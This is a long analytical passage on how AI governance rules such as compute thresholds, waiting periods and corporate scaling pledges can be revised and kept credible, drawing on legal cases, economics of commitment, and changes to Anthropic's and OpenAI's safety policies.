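The easiest mechanism leaves a rule's wording alone and changes how judges read it. A purpose clause states what the rule is for, and may require courts to read every other provision in the way that best serves that purpose. Suppose Congress required a 14-day wait after a model's training ends, and stated that the wait was meant to give evaluators time to test the model before it helps build the next one. If a company's models never stopped learning, a judge could rely on the clause to hold that each substantial update counts as the end of training.

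A purpose clause can help when a rule misses a category or when a company follows the rule's wording while defeating its purpose, since both lead to arguments about what a word covers. It can't fix a number that has gone out of date, because no judge would read "14 days" as three months. It also has no effect until somebody sues, and a ruling may take years.

*The governance misspecification problem* reports little empirical evidence for or against purpose clauses, although courts have relied on them in several important decisions. It argues that even judges who normally keep to the literal text must follow an explicit instruction in that text to consider the purpose. The case about the Rio music player suggests that a purpose clause may not always prevail. A Senate report had explained that the Audio Home Recording Act was meant to stop people making copies of copies. The judges accepted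 that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but they followed its definitions. A purpose clause in the Act itself would have carried more weight than a committee's report, but it might still not have changed the outcome, because Congress had expressly excluded recordings on computer drives.

Purpose clauses also make a rule less predictable, because a company has to guess how a judge will interpret the purpose, much as it would under a standard.

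### Scheduled review

A legislature can instead order an agency to review a rule every few years, so nobody has to notice a problem first. In principle the reviewers could find any of the four failures, though they would need access to companies' records to detect relabelling or evasion.

According to *The governance misspecification problem*, American agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality. One likely reason is that the agency reviewing a rule is usually the one that wrote it, and it faces no consequences for concluding that the rule is working well. The paper adds that reviews often work well in other countries, and that many experts still recommend them.

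Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, examined eight European digital laws, including the AI Act, against 14 criteria for how well a law can adapt. Six of the laws use phrases such as "where appropriate" that let the Commission treat a review as optional. Reviews typically come every three to five years, and the first one for the Cyber Resilience Act is not due until 2030. The AI Act does better, with a yearly review of its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but after a technological breakthrough the Commission may propose a revision and does not have to. Schrepel's evidence comes from the texts of the laws, so it is of limited use for judging whether the Commission has neglected to review or revise them in practice.

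How often a review needs to happen depends on how fast the rule decays. Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because models trained with that much compute are dangerous, and the compute needed to build an equally dangerous model then falls by a factor of three every year. (This is the lowest of the estimates that Barnett reports.) After t years without a change,

gap = compute the threshold allows ÷ compute the danger now requires = 3ᵗ

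If each review immediately restores the threshold to the right level, the gap just before any review due on that date is as follows:

| Time since the rule began | Review every six months | Review every two years | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 1.7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 years | 1.7 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 years | 1.7 | 9 | 81 |
| 6 years | 1.7 | 9 | 729 |

A gap of 1.7 is probably smaller than the error in the original threshold. With a gap of 9, a developer could build a model well past the danger point without coming near the limit, and with a gap of 729, the limit has no connection to the danger.

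Review decisions take time to come into force. If reviews happen every T years and each decision takes d years to take effect, the largest gap is 3 raised to the power T + d. A six-monthly review whose decisions take 18 months therefore lets the gap reach 9, the same as a two-yearly review with immediate effect. A legislature gains little by ordering frequent reviews if it leaves a slow procedure in place. At the top of Barnett's range, a factor of 60 a year, even a six-monthly review with immediate effect would let the gap reach nearly 8.

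### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a rule on a fixed day unless the legislature renews it. A review also happens on a set date, but the rule stays in force if nobody acts. With an expiry date, supporters of an outdated rule have to make a case for keeping it, which nobody had to do for the supercomputer limit. An expiry date does not close any gaps in the rule while it is in force.

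Expiry dates have had mixed results. The statute behind most American export controls, including those on computers, lapsed several times, most recently in 2001. Presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring national emergencies, so exporters followed much the same rules as before, and Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, did end in 2004, although researchers had not settled whether it worked.

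A rule restraining AI could lapse in the same way, because its opponents would only have to block the vote to renew it. Companies would also know the expiry date in advance and could prepare a large training run to begin the day after.

### Delegated updating in the EU's AI Act

Legislators can avoid voting on every change by giving an agency power over the details. The AI Act does this for its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also update the criteria, including number of parameters, training data and number of users, for designating a model that falls below the threshold.

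To make a change, the Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Commission does not need Parliament's full approval. A new threshold could therefore take effect within months of a decision, whereas the Act took more than three years from proposal to law.

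This is a good way to fix an outdated number, and new indicators could cover some models that a count of training compute misses. It does little about relabelling or evasion.

As of 2026, the Commission has not yet used its power to change the threshold, which is still 10²⁵. It may have good reason to wait, because experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold, so the delay doesn't show that the mechanism has failed. But the Commission could wait indefinitely, because the Act sets a deadline only for Parliament and the Council to object.

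Schrepel's main complaint is that only the Commission can start a revision under the AI Act and the seven other laws he examined. He would keep principles in the main statute, let technical thresholds change through secondary rules, and give national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups the power to force a review once some measurable condition is met. The compute threshold can already be changed through secondary rules. Letting other bodies force a review would help when the Commission fails to act, though companies would presumably try to use the same power to get inconvenient rules reopened.

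He also says, incorrectly, that the Commission can add uses to the Act's high-risk list but cannot remove them. The article that lets the Commission add uses also lets it remove one if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. The Act does make it harder to remove a use than to add one, which is defensible when a mistaken removal could do much more harm than a mistaken addition.

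Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global ceiling on training compute, which an expert panel would meet regularly to revise. The panel would have the same strengths as the Commission's power, but it would also need a way to choose the new ceiling.

### Emergency rulemaking

An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments, and wait 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. The agency can skip some of this if it has "good cause", or issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before going through the remaining steps. The agency itself decides that the matter is urgent, although a court may later disagree.

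Emergency rules are most useful against evasion, because a company that has found a way round the wording will not wait for a scheduled review. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department announced an interim final rule extending its controls on AI chips to Nvidia's A800 and H800, which were designed to fit under the previous limits. The department waived the 30-day wait, and *The governance misspecification problem* says the rule took effect in less than a week. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said she would "control it the very next day" if companies redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI.

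Nvidia had been offering the A800 for most of a year. The procedure took days, but officials had needed months to decide to use it. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the usual rulemaking requirements. An agency that regulated training runs inside the United States could not count on the same exemption, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would have a strong reason to challenge the agency's claim of good cause.

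### Rules that update themselves

If revisions are slow mainly because officials take a long time to decide, a legislature could write the adjustments into the rule in advance, most simply as a timetable. For example, a threshold could fall by a factor of three each year. This removes the delay, but the threshold stays accurate only as long as the compute needed for the same danger falls at that rate. If that compute actually falls by a factor of ten each year, an initially accurate threshold will be about 3.3 times too high after one year and about 11 times too high after two.

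Al Ramiah and colleagues would measure the change instead. They suggest adjusting a compute ceiling when some model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. In its simplest form,

new ceiling = old ceiling × (compute needed now ÷ compute needed before)

If a set of tests once took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pass and a new model passes with 10²⁴, a ceiling of 10²⁵ falls by the same factor, to 2 × 10²⁴. The proposal calls for a broad set of tests, because a test for one particular danger could miss others, and a large safety margin, because the science of testing is immature.

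This would make a ceiling track the danger more closely than a timetable could, but it would give developers a reason to hide what they have learned. A company that revealed a more efficient training method would lower the ceiling for everyone, including itself. The regulator would do better to take its measurements from auditors with access to the company's research than from published results.

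AI Futures Project would adjust its compute floors in a similar way, raising them if a capability index climbed faster than the government wanted. Companies would be tempted to hide progress here too, by keeping their scores low.

Another way to avoid revising a number is to limit the rate of progress. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the points at which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say that automated AI research would require stronger safeguards. They looked for a threshold that all three had implicitly accepted, and settled on a rate of progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend, sustained for at least three months.

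To measure progress they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a company's new model scores Cₙ and an earlier one scored Cₘ, and the company released them at times tₙ and tₘ, then

rate of progress = (Cₙ − Cₘ) ÷ (tₙ − tₘ)

The company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times its baseline and the two releases are at least three months apart. Anterola and colleagues tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored 161, and a model released 134 days earlier scored 145, so the rate of progress was about 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's baseline, calculated from two models of 2024 and 2025, was about 16.4 points a year. The new rate was about 2.7 times the baseline, a large acceleration but well short of the fivefold threshold.

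The baseline has to stay fixed. Suppose progress doubles in speed every year and officials recalculate the baseline annually. Each year's progress is only twice the baseline, so no company ever crosses the threshold, even though the rate rises eightfold in three years. Like Mehta's scale for autonomy, a limit set relative to the current frontier moves with the industry, so it never looks out of date but cannot stop the whole industry from becoming more dangerous.

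A company could also game the measurement by delaying a release. A gain of 24 points in 100 days would be 5.4 times Anthropic's baseline, but holding the release back another 30 days would reduce the measured rate to 4.1 times. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the day a model became available inside the company, and accept that this might need outside auditors.

Their test also detects a jump only after the company has the model that made it and can use that model to build the next one. They defend this as making the threshold a minimum that every company should be willing to accept. That is reasonable for reaching agreement, but it leaves little time to act.

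To keep the rule up to date, somebody also has to keep adding harder benchmarks to the index as models master the old ones. Anthropic calculates its scores from its own selection of benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The Institute for Progress (IFP) noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's figures showed the Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration. A rule tied to "the index" could have tightened or stayed the same, depending on which version a legislature had named.

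### Treaties and rules built into chips

International rules are harder to revise because usually no legislature can outvote a country that objects. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body make some of the decisions that would go out of date soonest, such as which training methods to approve, so that body could add a missed category without a new treaty.

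The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some evidence of how long such decisions take. Its members can change the lists of controlled chemicals quickly, because a change recommended by the executive council goes through if no member objects within 90 days. Yet they made no changes until November 2019, when they agreed on the first additions. That was 22 years after the Convention took effect and 20 months after attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent that was not on the lists. At a factor of three a year, a 20-month delay opens a gap of more than a factor of six. Weapons chemistry changes more slowly than AI, so the members had less reason to hurry, but the case shows that revisions can be slow even when a quick procedure is available.

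In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a way to make revisions reach every user. Each AI chip would contain a secure processor that lets the chip do only what the current rules allow. New rules would arrive as software updates signed by every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. Each update would expire after a set period, such as three months, and a chip without a valid update would lock down.

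This reverses the usual effect of an expiry date. When a legislature fails to renew an ordinary rule, the restraint ends, but if the approvers failed to agree here, the computing would stop. Any one of them could then demand concessions from the others by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules while negotiations continued.

Extensions allow a new kind of cheating, in which every approver signs a stricter update but some also secretly sign an extension of the old rules for use in a hidden data centre. The chips there would be unable to detect that a newer update existed. Possible remedies are to require more signatures for an extension, to have chips report which version they are running, and to keep each approver's signing key in a device that will not sign conflicting versions.

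Requiring every approver to sign new rules protects countries from abuse, but it lets the approver least worried about a risk decide when the rules tighten. Voting would be faster. If an update needs k of n votes, a country can block it alone only if it holds more than n − k votes, which is at least four when seven of ten are needed. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, which would bring back much of the problem with requiring unanimity.

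They also consider a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. It would be easy to build, because users could decline any update that gave them no new options. Governments might adopt it after a frightening accident, first banning every large computation and then permitting particular kinds as people showed them to be safe. Users would not have to fear that a later government would add abusive restrictions.

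A ratchet can correct only rules that forbid too much. If somebody found a way round the rules, or a flaw in the original software, nobody could force users to install the repair. Better training methods make the problem worse, because the threshold in the calculation above had to fall by a factor of three each year to keep its meaning, and under a ratchet it cannot fall at all. The "no review" column is then the best case, and every relaxation widens the gap. Aarne and Petrie recognise the problem of algorithmic progress, and think that in many cases it would be better to start with permissive rules and tighten them as evidence of danger appeared.

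All of this is still only a design. They expect many existing commercial security chips to be too insecure for rival states to rely on.

### Technology-neutral drafting

A rule that mentions no particular technique should need less revision when techniques change. This idea, called technology neutrality, has guided much European regulation since the late 1990s. For example, a government might cap carbon emissions without telling factories how to cut them. In AI research, the hope is that such rules will cover categories of work that a list of techniques would miss.

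The AI Act shows the limits of technology-neutral drafting. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI broadly and attached most duties to particular uses, such as hiring. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators had to deal with models that had no particular use. The broad definition covered these models, but few of the duties fitted them. Legislators therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models, including the compute threshold, which is not technology-neutral. Schrepel takes this as proof that nobody can draft rules for unpredictable developments.

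Broad wording does sometimes cover techniques that appear later. In 1998 the US Congress banned any "technology, product, service, device" or component designed mainly to break the protection on copyrighted works. One of the law's architects said it was aimed at "black boxes", physical devices like those used to unscramble cable television. The boxes never became common because pirates used free software instead, but the wording was broad enough for courts to apply the ban to that software. *The governance misspecification problem* counts the law as a failure because courts also applied it to web links and it conflicted with freedom of speech. Still, it kept up with pirates much better than the Audio Home Recording Act did.

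Broad wording can also cover conduct that nobody meant to forbid. American law makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization", which read literally could include sharing a password with a spouse. Prosecutors charged several people under this law for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's computer policy. Judges in effect revised the statute by settling on narrower readings, but they did so case by case, and only after people had been prosecuted.

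### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues expect revision, since they advise regulators to begin with principles and move towards rules. For each requirement, they ask how specific it should be at most and whether the legislature, a regulator or somebody else should specify it. They apply these questions separately to nine safety practices, including testing models and protecting their weights, so a regulator could fix a rule for one practice without fixing one for another.

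Regulating by broad principle mainly guards against rules going out of date and against companies following the letter of the rules without making anything safer. A principle such as "keep systems safe" covers a new technique as soon as it appears. But companies have more room to argue that they already comply, and inspectors need more skill to prove otherwise.

The plan sets no date or measurement that would trigger the move from a principle to a rule, so the regulator decides when it knows enough. In a field that changes every few months, it might never feel ready, and a company that preferred the principle could always point to a new uncertainty. Rules that slow research are also most useful before the danger is well understood, which is when this approach would produce the fewest. A government could reasonably follow Schuett and colleagues on how to test a model but adopt a fixed waiting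 period from the start.

### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying rules to companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A covered company would have duties concerning all its risky activities, such as how it protects secret methods and uses models internally.

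They expect such a trigger to need changing less often because leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do. Legislators without technical expertise can also follow a change in spending more easily. A company that adopted a new training technique would still be covered, even if the rules had not anticipated that technique. Companies could also report on all their models at regular intervals, which would avoid some disputes about whether an updated model is a new one.

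They argue that regularly updating a compute threshold would not achieve the same thing, because training compute is becoming less informative and the agency would have to keep deciding what to count. For example, a model above the threshold might discover a more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a model below the threshold. The agency would have to decide whether the rule should cover the new model, and whether it should still do so if people contributed half the ideas. It could answer these questions, but each answer would require another revision of the rule.

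A company might try to evade the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that such a split would be obvious among five to ten leading American developers. A company near the threshold could more plausibly describe some of its research as something else, the reverse of what the Chinese firms did when they relabelled office expenses as research.

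Ball and Ramakrishnan take under-inclusion more seriously. If methods improve until a company can build a dangerous model for $50 million, a law that covers only the largest spenders will miss it. A spending trigger also goes out of date, because $1 billion buys more capability each year. This matters little for watching the few companies at the frontier, but a government could not rely on the trigger to keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

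A spending trigger also determines only who has duties. If those duties include a 14-day wait or a compute floor, the government will still have to revise them.

### Acting only after a threshold

Under IFP's plan, no limit would apply until a company's automated research crossed a danger threshold. Incentives would then move its staff and compute to safer work, including protecting society against misuse.

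A rule that takes effect only at a set threshold appeals to people who disagree about how fast AI will improve. Someone who doubts that AI can automate research has little reason to oppose a rule they expect never to take effect. A mistaken rule of this kind also does no damage until the threshold is reached, whereas a compute ceiling can block harmless projects from its first day.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would draft the thresholds with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and independent evaluators. Its guidelines would also cover how much human oversight automated research needs, how to divide resources between capability and safety, and how to move researchers and compute without ruining the companies. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and to be able to place its own staff inside the companies.

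But IFP does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines. If a threshold were crossed, officials would consider moving resources, and IFP says they need not follow the guidelines exactly. It sees most of the value in government and industry planning in advance for a sudden jump in capability. The plan is easy to revise because officials can depart from it when a threshold is crossed. However, this also leaves the hardest decision until then, when the companies will be making their fastest progress and have the most to lose by stopping.

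The thresholds could go out of date before they were triggered, and fewer people would notice than if the rule were already constraining someone, because no company would complain about a threshold set too high. CAISI would have to keep testing whether dangerous research had become possible below the threshold, and IFP's own account of conflicting measurements of progress suggests that officials might disagree about when a company had crossed it.

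## Does a rule that can be revised still restrain anyone?

A company that expects officials to set IFP's guidelines aside once it crosses a threshold has little reason to plan around them. The same is true of any rule that its makers can change at will, because people act on what they expect the rule to be when it is applied. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s.

### Promises that fall due later

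*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government can announce that it will never build levees there, and if people believed it, they would live elsewhere. But people foresee that once the houses exist, the government's better choice will be to protect them, so they build.

Suppose living on the flood plain is worth $3 million more to the families than living elsewhere, a levee costs $10 million, and a flood without one would do $20 million of damage. Once the houses are built, a sensible government spends $10 million on the levee to avoid losing $20 million. The families gain $3 million, but the country is $7 million worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. If the government could not build levees, the families would compare a gain of $3 million with a loss of $20 million and stay away.

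Nobody in this story is stupid or short-sighted. At each date the government weighs the whole future correctly, but by the time it chooses, people have already acted on their guess about its choice. The committee for the Nobel Prize (2004), which honoured Kydland and Prescott partly for this paper, calls this the time consistency problem. Their main example was inflation. In their model,

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

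If the natural rate of unemployment is 5 per cent and λ is a half, unexpected inflation of 4 per cent cuts unemployment to 3 per cent. Once people learn to expect 4 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 per cent and prices keep rising. A government that had no power to choose inflation would have had the same unemployment with stable prices.

A company's pledge to pause has the same structure. Much of its effect comes early, when rivals make similar pledges, cautious researchers take jobs there and legislators feel less need to act. When the pause falls due, those decisions are in the past. The company then compares B, what it would lose by keeping the promise, with R, what it would lose by changing it. Outsiders should believe the promise only if

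R > B

Suppose a company has pledged to pause its AI research. Pausing while rivals carry on would cost it $1 billion, but changing the policy would cost only $300 million in resignations and lost goodwill. Nobody should rely on that pledge, because the company would save money by abandoning it. The company could make revision more expensive, or it could promise to pause only if its rivals do. Pausing alongside its rivals would cost it perhaps $200 million in lost customers, which is less than the cost of changing the policy, so people could believe the promise. But the promise would not restrain the company if its rivals kept going.

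### Free choice inside a limit

The flood plain example has one right answer that everyone knows from the start, but makers of AI rules expect to learn things later that they would want to act on. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who wants to save but knows that they will be tempted to spend and that they may also have a genuine need for the money. If an outsider could verify the need, a contract could state what to do in each case, but only the person can tell whether the need is real.

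The solution is to require a minimum level of saving and leave people free to choose above it. A tempted person behaves like an untempted person with a greater need, so moderate spending could reflect a real need, and it is worth leaving the person free to choose it. Beyond a certain point, no need could justify the spending, so freedom to go further has no value. The best limit on spending is somewhat below that point.

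An AI example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose the right amount of compute for a company to use on some risky kind of experiment varies each quarter from 0 to 100 units, with every amount equally likely. Only the company learns the right amount, and it always wants to use more. Let the harm be the square of the difference between the amount it uses and the right amount.

| Arrangement | Average harm if the company wants 25% too much | Average harm if it wants twice the right amount |
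|---|---|---|
| The company chooses freely | 208 | 3,333 |
| The regulator fixes 50 units | 833 | 833 |
| The company chooses freely up to the best limit | 93 (limit of 83) | 370 (limit of 67) |

The best limit equals the average right amount in the quarters when the limit binds. In the middle column, the company hits a limit of 83 whenever the right amount is above 67, and the amounts from 67 to 100 average 83. Free choice is better than a fixed amount when temptation is mild and much worse when it is strong, but free choice under a limit beats both. The limit should tighten as temptation grows, which Amador and colleagues also prove for savings. They apply the same reasoning to constitutional spending caps on governments that like spending more than their citizens do.

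Amador and colleagues show that a plain limit is the best arrangement only if the likelihood of a need does not fall too sharply as the need gets larger. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected two of their results and found further cases in which the best arrangement includes deliberate waste. For example, an AI company might be allowed to exceed the limit if it leaves some chips idle for a month. A company with a real need would accept this condition more readily than one that was merely tempted.

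In the original model, each period's need is also unrelated to the last. Halac and Yared extended the model to governments whose circumstances persist, which is closer to AI, where a discovery about risk is still true the following year. They found that the best rule to adopt at the outset then differs from the one the government would choose later, which is the same problem as in the flood plain example.

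All of this assumes that someone can prevent the limit from being changed. The saver can use an account that blocks withdrawals until a later date, but a company that writes its own safety policy can also rewrite it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

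GovAI reports that the company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on every frontier developer and a company that stops alone falls behind. In other words, B had turned out to be very large. Anthropic (2026) also said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provision for external review, and an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

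Someone at Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A commenter on the LessWrong copy quoted an earlier essay on such commitments, which said that developers would delay if necessary until safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it odd to read into this an unstated exception for when others did not delay, but granted that the essay also discussed escape clauses.

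The policy's text partly supports each side. The 2023 version mentioned loosening the restrictions only in case of an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Readers of that version had 16 months' warning, but people who relied on the 2023 version were told much less than the post suggests.

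Anthropic made a smaller change at a more awkward time in May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under a stricter security standard. It narrowed the range of insiders that the standard had to guard against. Kydland and Prescott's argument gives a reason to expect this, because the requirement became burdensome just as Anthropic had to meet it. A more innocent explanation is that people find the faults in a requirement when they first try to meet it. The timing fits both explanations, so an outsider would have to judge whether the change itself was reasonable.

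Anthropic publishes the old versions of its policy, several with the changes marked. By 26 May 2026 it had released three more versions after 3.0. A rival deciding whether to match a policy that changes this often can't be confident that it will last, even though frequent revision doesn't prove that the policy is getting weaker.

Amodei has since promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei would recognise that point, or why he would then stop. The promise has no threshold, and nobody outside the company could invoke it.

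A 2025 OpenAI clause allows the company to relax its requirements when a rival is less careful. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that it was not meaningfully increasing the overall danger. This is more honest than an unconditional promise that nobody believes. But OpenAI itself decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether its own adjustment is harmless. Rodriguez complains more broadly that each company sets its own limits, evaluates its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes.

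Companies sometimes hold back even when no rule binds them. In 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, which Rodriguez calls an expensive and admirable decision. But rivals could not have counted on the pause, so it gave them no reason to slow down too.

### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Some of Anthropic's critics say it broke an earlier and larger promise not to advance the frontier of AI capability at all. Anthropic's March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* is the closest public statement to such a promise. It said that Anthropic generally did not publish its capability research because the company did not want to speed up progress. It also said that Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had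 narrowed.

A month later, TechCrunch reported on a document for investors in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best at the time. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. Several people on LessWrong then said they had understood Anthropic to have ruled this out. They cited Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, who had reportedly got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Others replied that Anthropic had made no such commitment in public.

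The public record shows that Anthropic was reluctant to speed up progress and once decided to delay a release, but not that it made a promise. Moskovitz may well have heard something stronger in private, or he may have mistaken a sincere account of the company's plans for a commitment. Either way, nobody could hold Anthropic to it, because there was no agreed text and "meaningfully" was open to many readings. The company's current 14-day waiting period applies only when it advances the frontier, so the rule presupposes that it will.

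### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Biology's 14-day rule forbids researchers to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. An American ethics board proposed the limit in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984. At about 14 days, the primitive streak appears, which is the first sign of the body's layout, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee knew it could have chosen another stage. Warnock later defended a definite number partly because everyone can count to 14. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it in laws or guidelines.

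For most of the decades that the 14-day rule held, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. B was therefore close to zero, so the rule's long survival is weaker evidence than it seems that an arbitrary line can hold. The rule did restrain research in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then ended their experiments to stay within the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed work beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. Its new guidelines called for public discussion and said that a specialised review might consider such projects where the law allowed them and the public broadly supported them.

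The society changed its guidelines soon after they began to get in researchers' way, as the economists would expect, but British law stayed the same. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended extending the limit to 28 days, which only Parliament could do. A scientist in Cambridge who wanted another week had to persuade people with no stake in the experiment, whereas Anthropic could drop its pledge without asking anyone outside the company.

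### When a regulator promises two things at once

A rule may also need revision because nobody could ever have kept it. Pacing proposals often include promises both to keep the danger below some ceiling and to finish before a rival catches up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out the conditions under which a regulator can guarantee both.

Gan models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Danger comes from running the current model and from advancing to a stronger one. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S that reduces both:

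monthly hazard = (danger of running the model + danger of advancing it) × e^(−S)

If S is zero, running the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month. The hazard is a rate, so it can exceed one. Held steady for a month, it would mean about a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. The final model's hazard must fall by a factor of about 57 to reach 0.0492.

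How long that takes depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Let a be its productivity relative to Gan's central value. If every chip did safety research, S would grow by at most 0.236a a month, so

months needed ≥ ln(57) ÷ (0.236 × a) ≈ 17.2 ÷ a

Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. If a is below 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 0.57, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

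This is a minimum, because some compute has to go to building the models. Gan describes a policy that works whenever the productivity a is at least 0.69. The laboratory does only safety research for a year, then develops its models on the original schedule, a year late. In Gan's scenario compute quadruples in that year, so capability research that would have taken half the laboratory's compute takes an eighth, and nearly all the rest can go to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, against 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services, including everything in the first two years. Gan leaves open whether some other policy would work when a is between 0.57 and 0.69.

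Customers lose less from the promise when the regulator knows more about *a*. If the regulator can rule out values of *a* below the central one, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research, and customers lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value.

Fixed shares of compute determine when each model arrives, so the risk varies with how productive safety research turns out to be. Gan's version of the compute floors gives safety 25 per cent of compute and capability research 7.7 per cent, and development always takes 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, these floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the slower laboratory spends longer running dangerous models. Under Gan's risk ceiling, the delay varies instead. It is 12 months in the central case, 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and 52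 months if it is a quarter as productive.

Gan calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year's lead over a rival come from AI Futures Project's worked example. The central productivity comes from the same group's guess that a strict regime would cut the risk to 40 per cent, a cut that Gan treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. A starting risk below 75 per cent would not change the 0.57 or the 0.69 if the ceiling fell in proportion. But the policy of learning first depends heavily on early safety research still being useful for later models. If half of that knowledge is lost as capability rises, the policy works only if productivity is higher than the central value.

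The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys, but it still shows why companies may doubt even a sincere regulator. If safety research proves unproductive, the regulator will have to break one of its two promises, and with a rival close behind, companies will guess that the regulator will drop the ceiling. If the regulator said at the outset which promise it would break, it would have less to revise later, and companies could plan for it.

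### A limit the regulator would keep anyway

Gan's regulator commits to a rule, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that needs no commitment. In their model, a company scales up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, and cannot scale it back down. People learn about the technology both by using it and by waiting. The company is more willing than society to take risks, because it either keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't.

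An adaptive speed limit caps how far the company may have scaled up by each date. The regulator moves the cap as it learns and charges the company nothing for staying below it. It sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across everything the company might know and every degree of this bias.

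The proof depends on what happens when the company chooses to go slower than the cap. Suppose scaling up now is worth 10 to society if the technology is good and −30 if it is bad. Waiting a year reveals which it is, and scaling up a good technology is then worth 9. The company gets the same gains as society but bears only a tenth of the harm.

| Chance that the technology is good | Society: now / wait | Company: now / wait |
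|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 / 7.2 | 7.4 / 7.2 |
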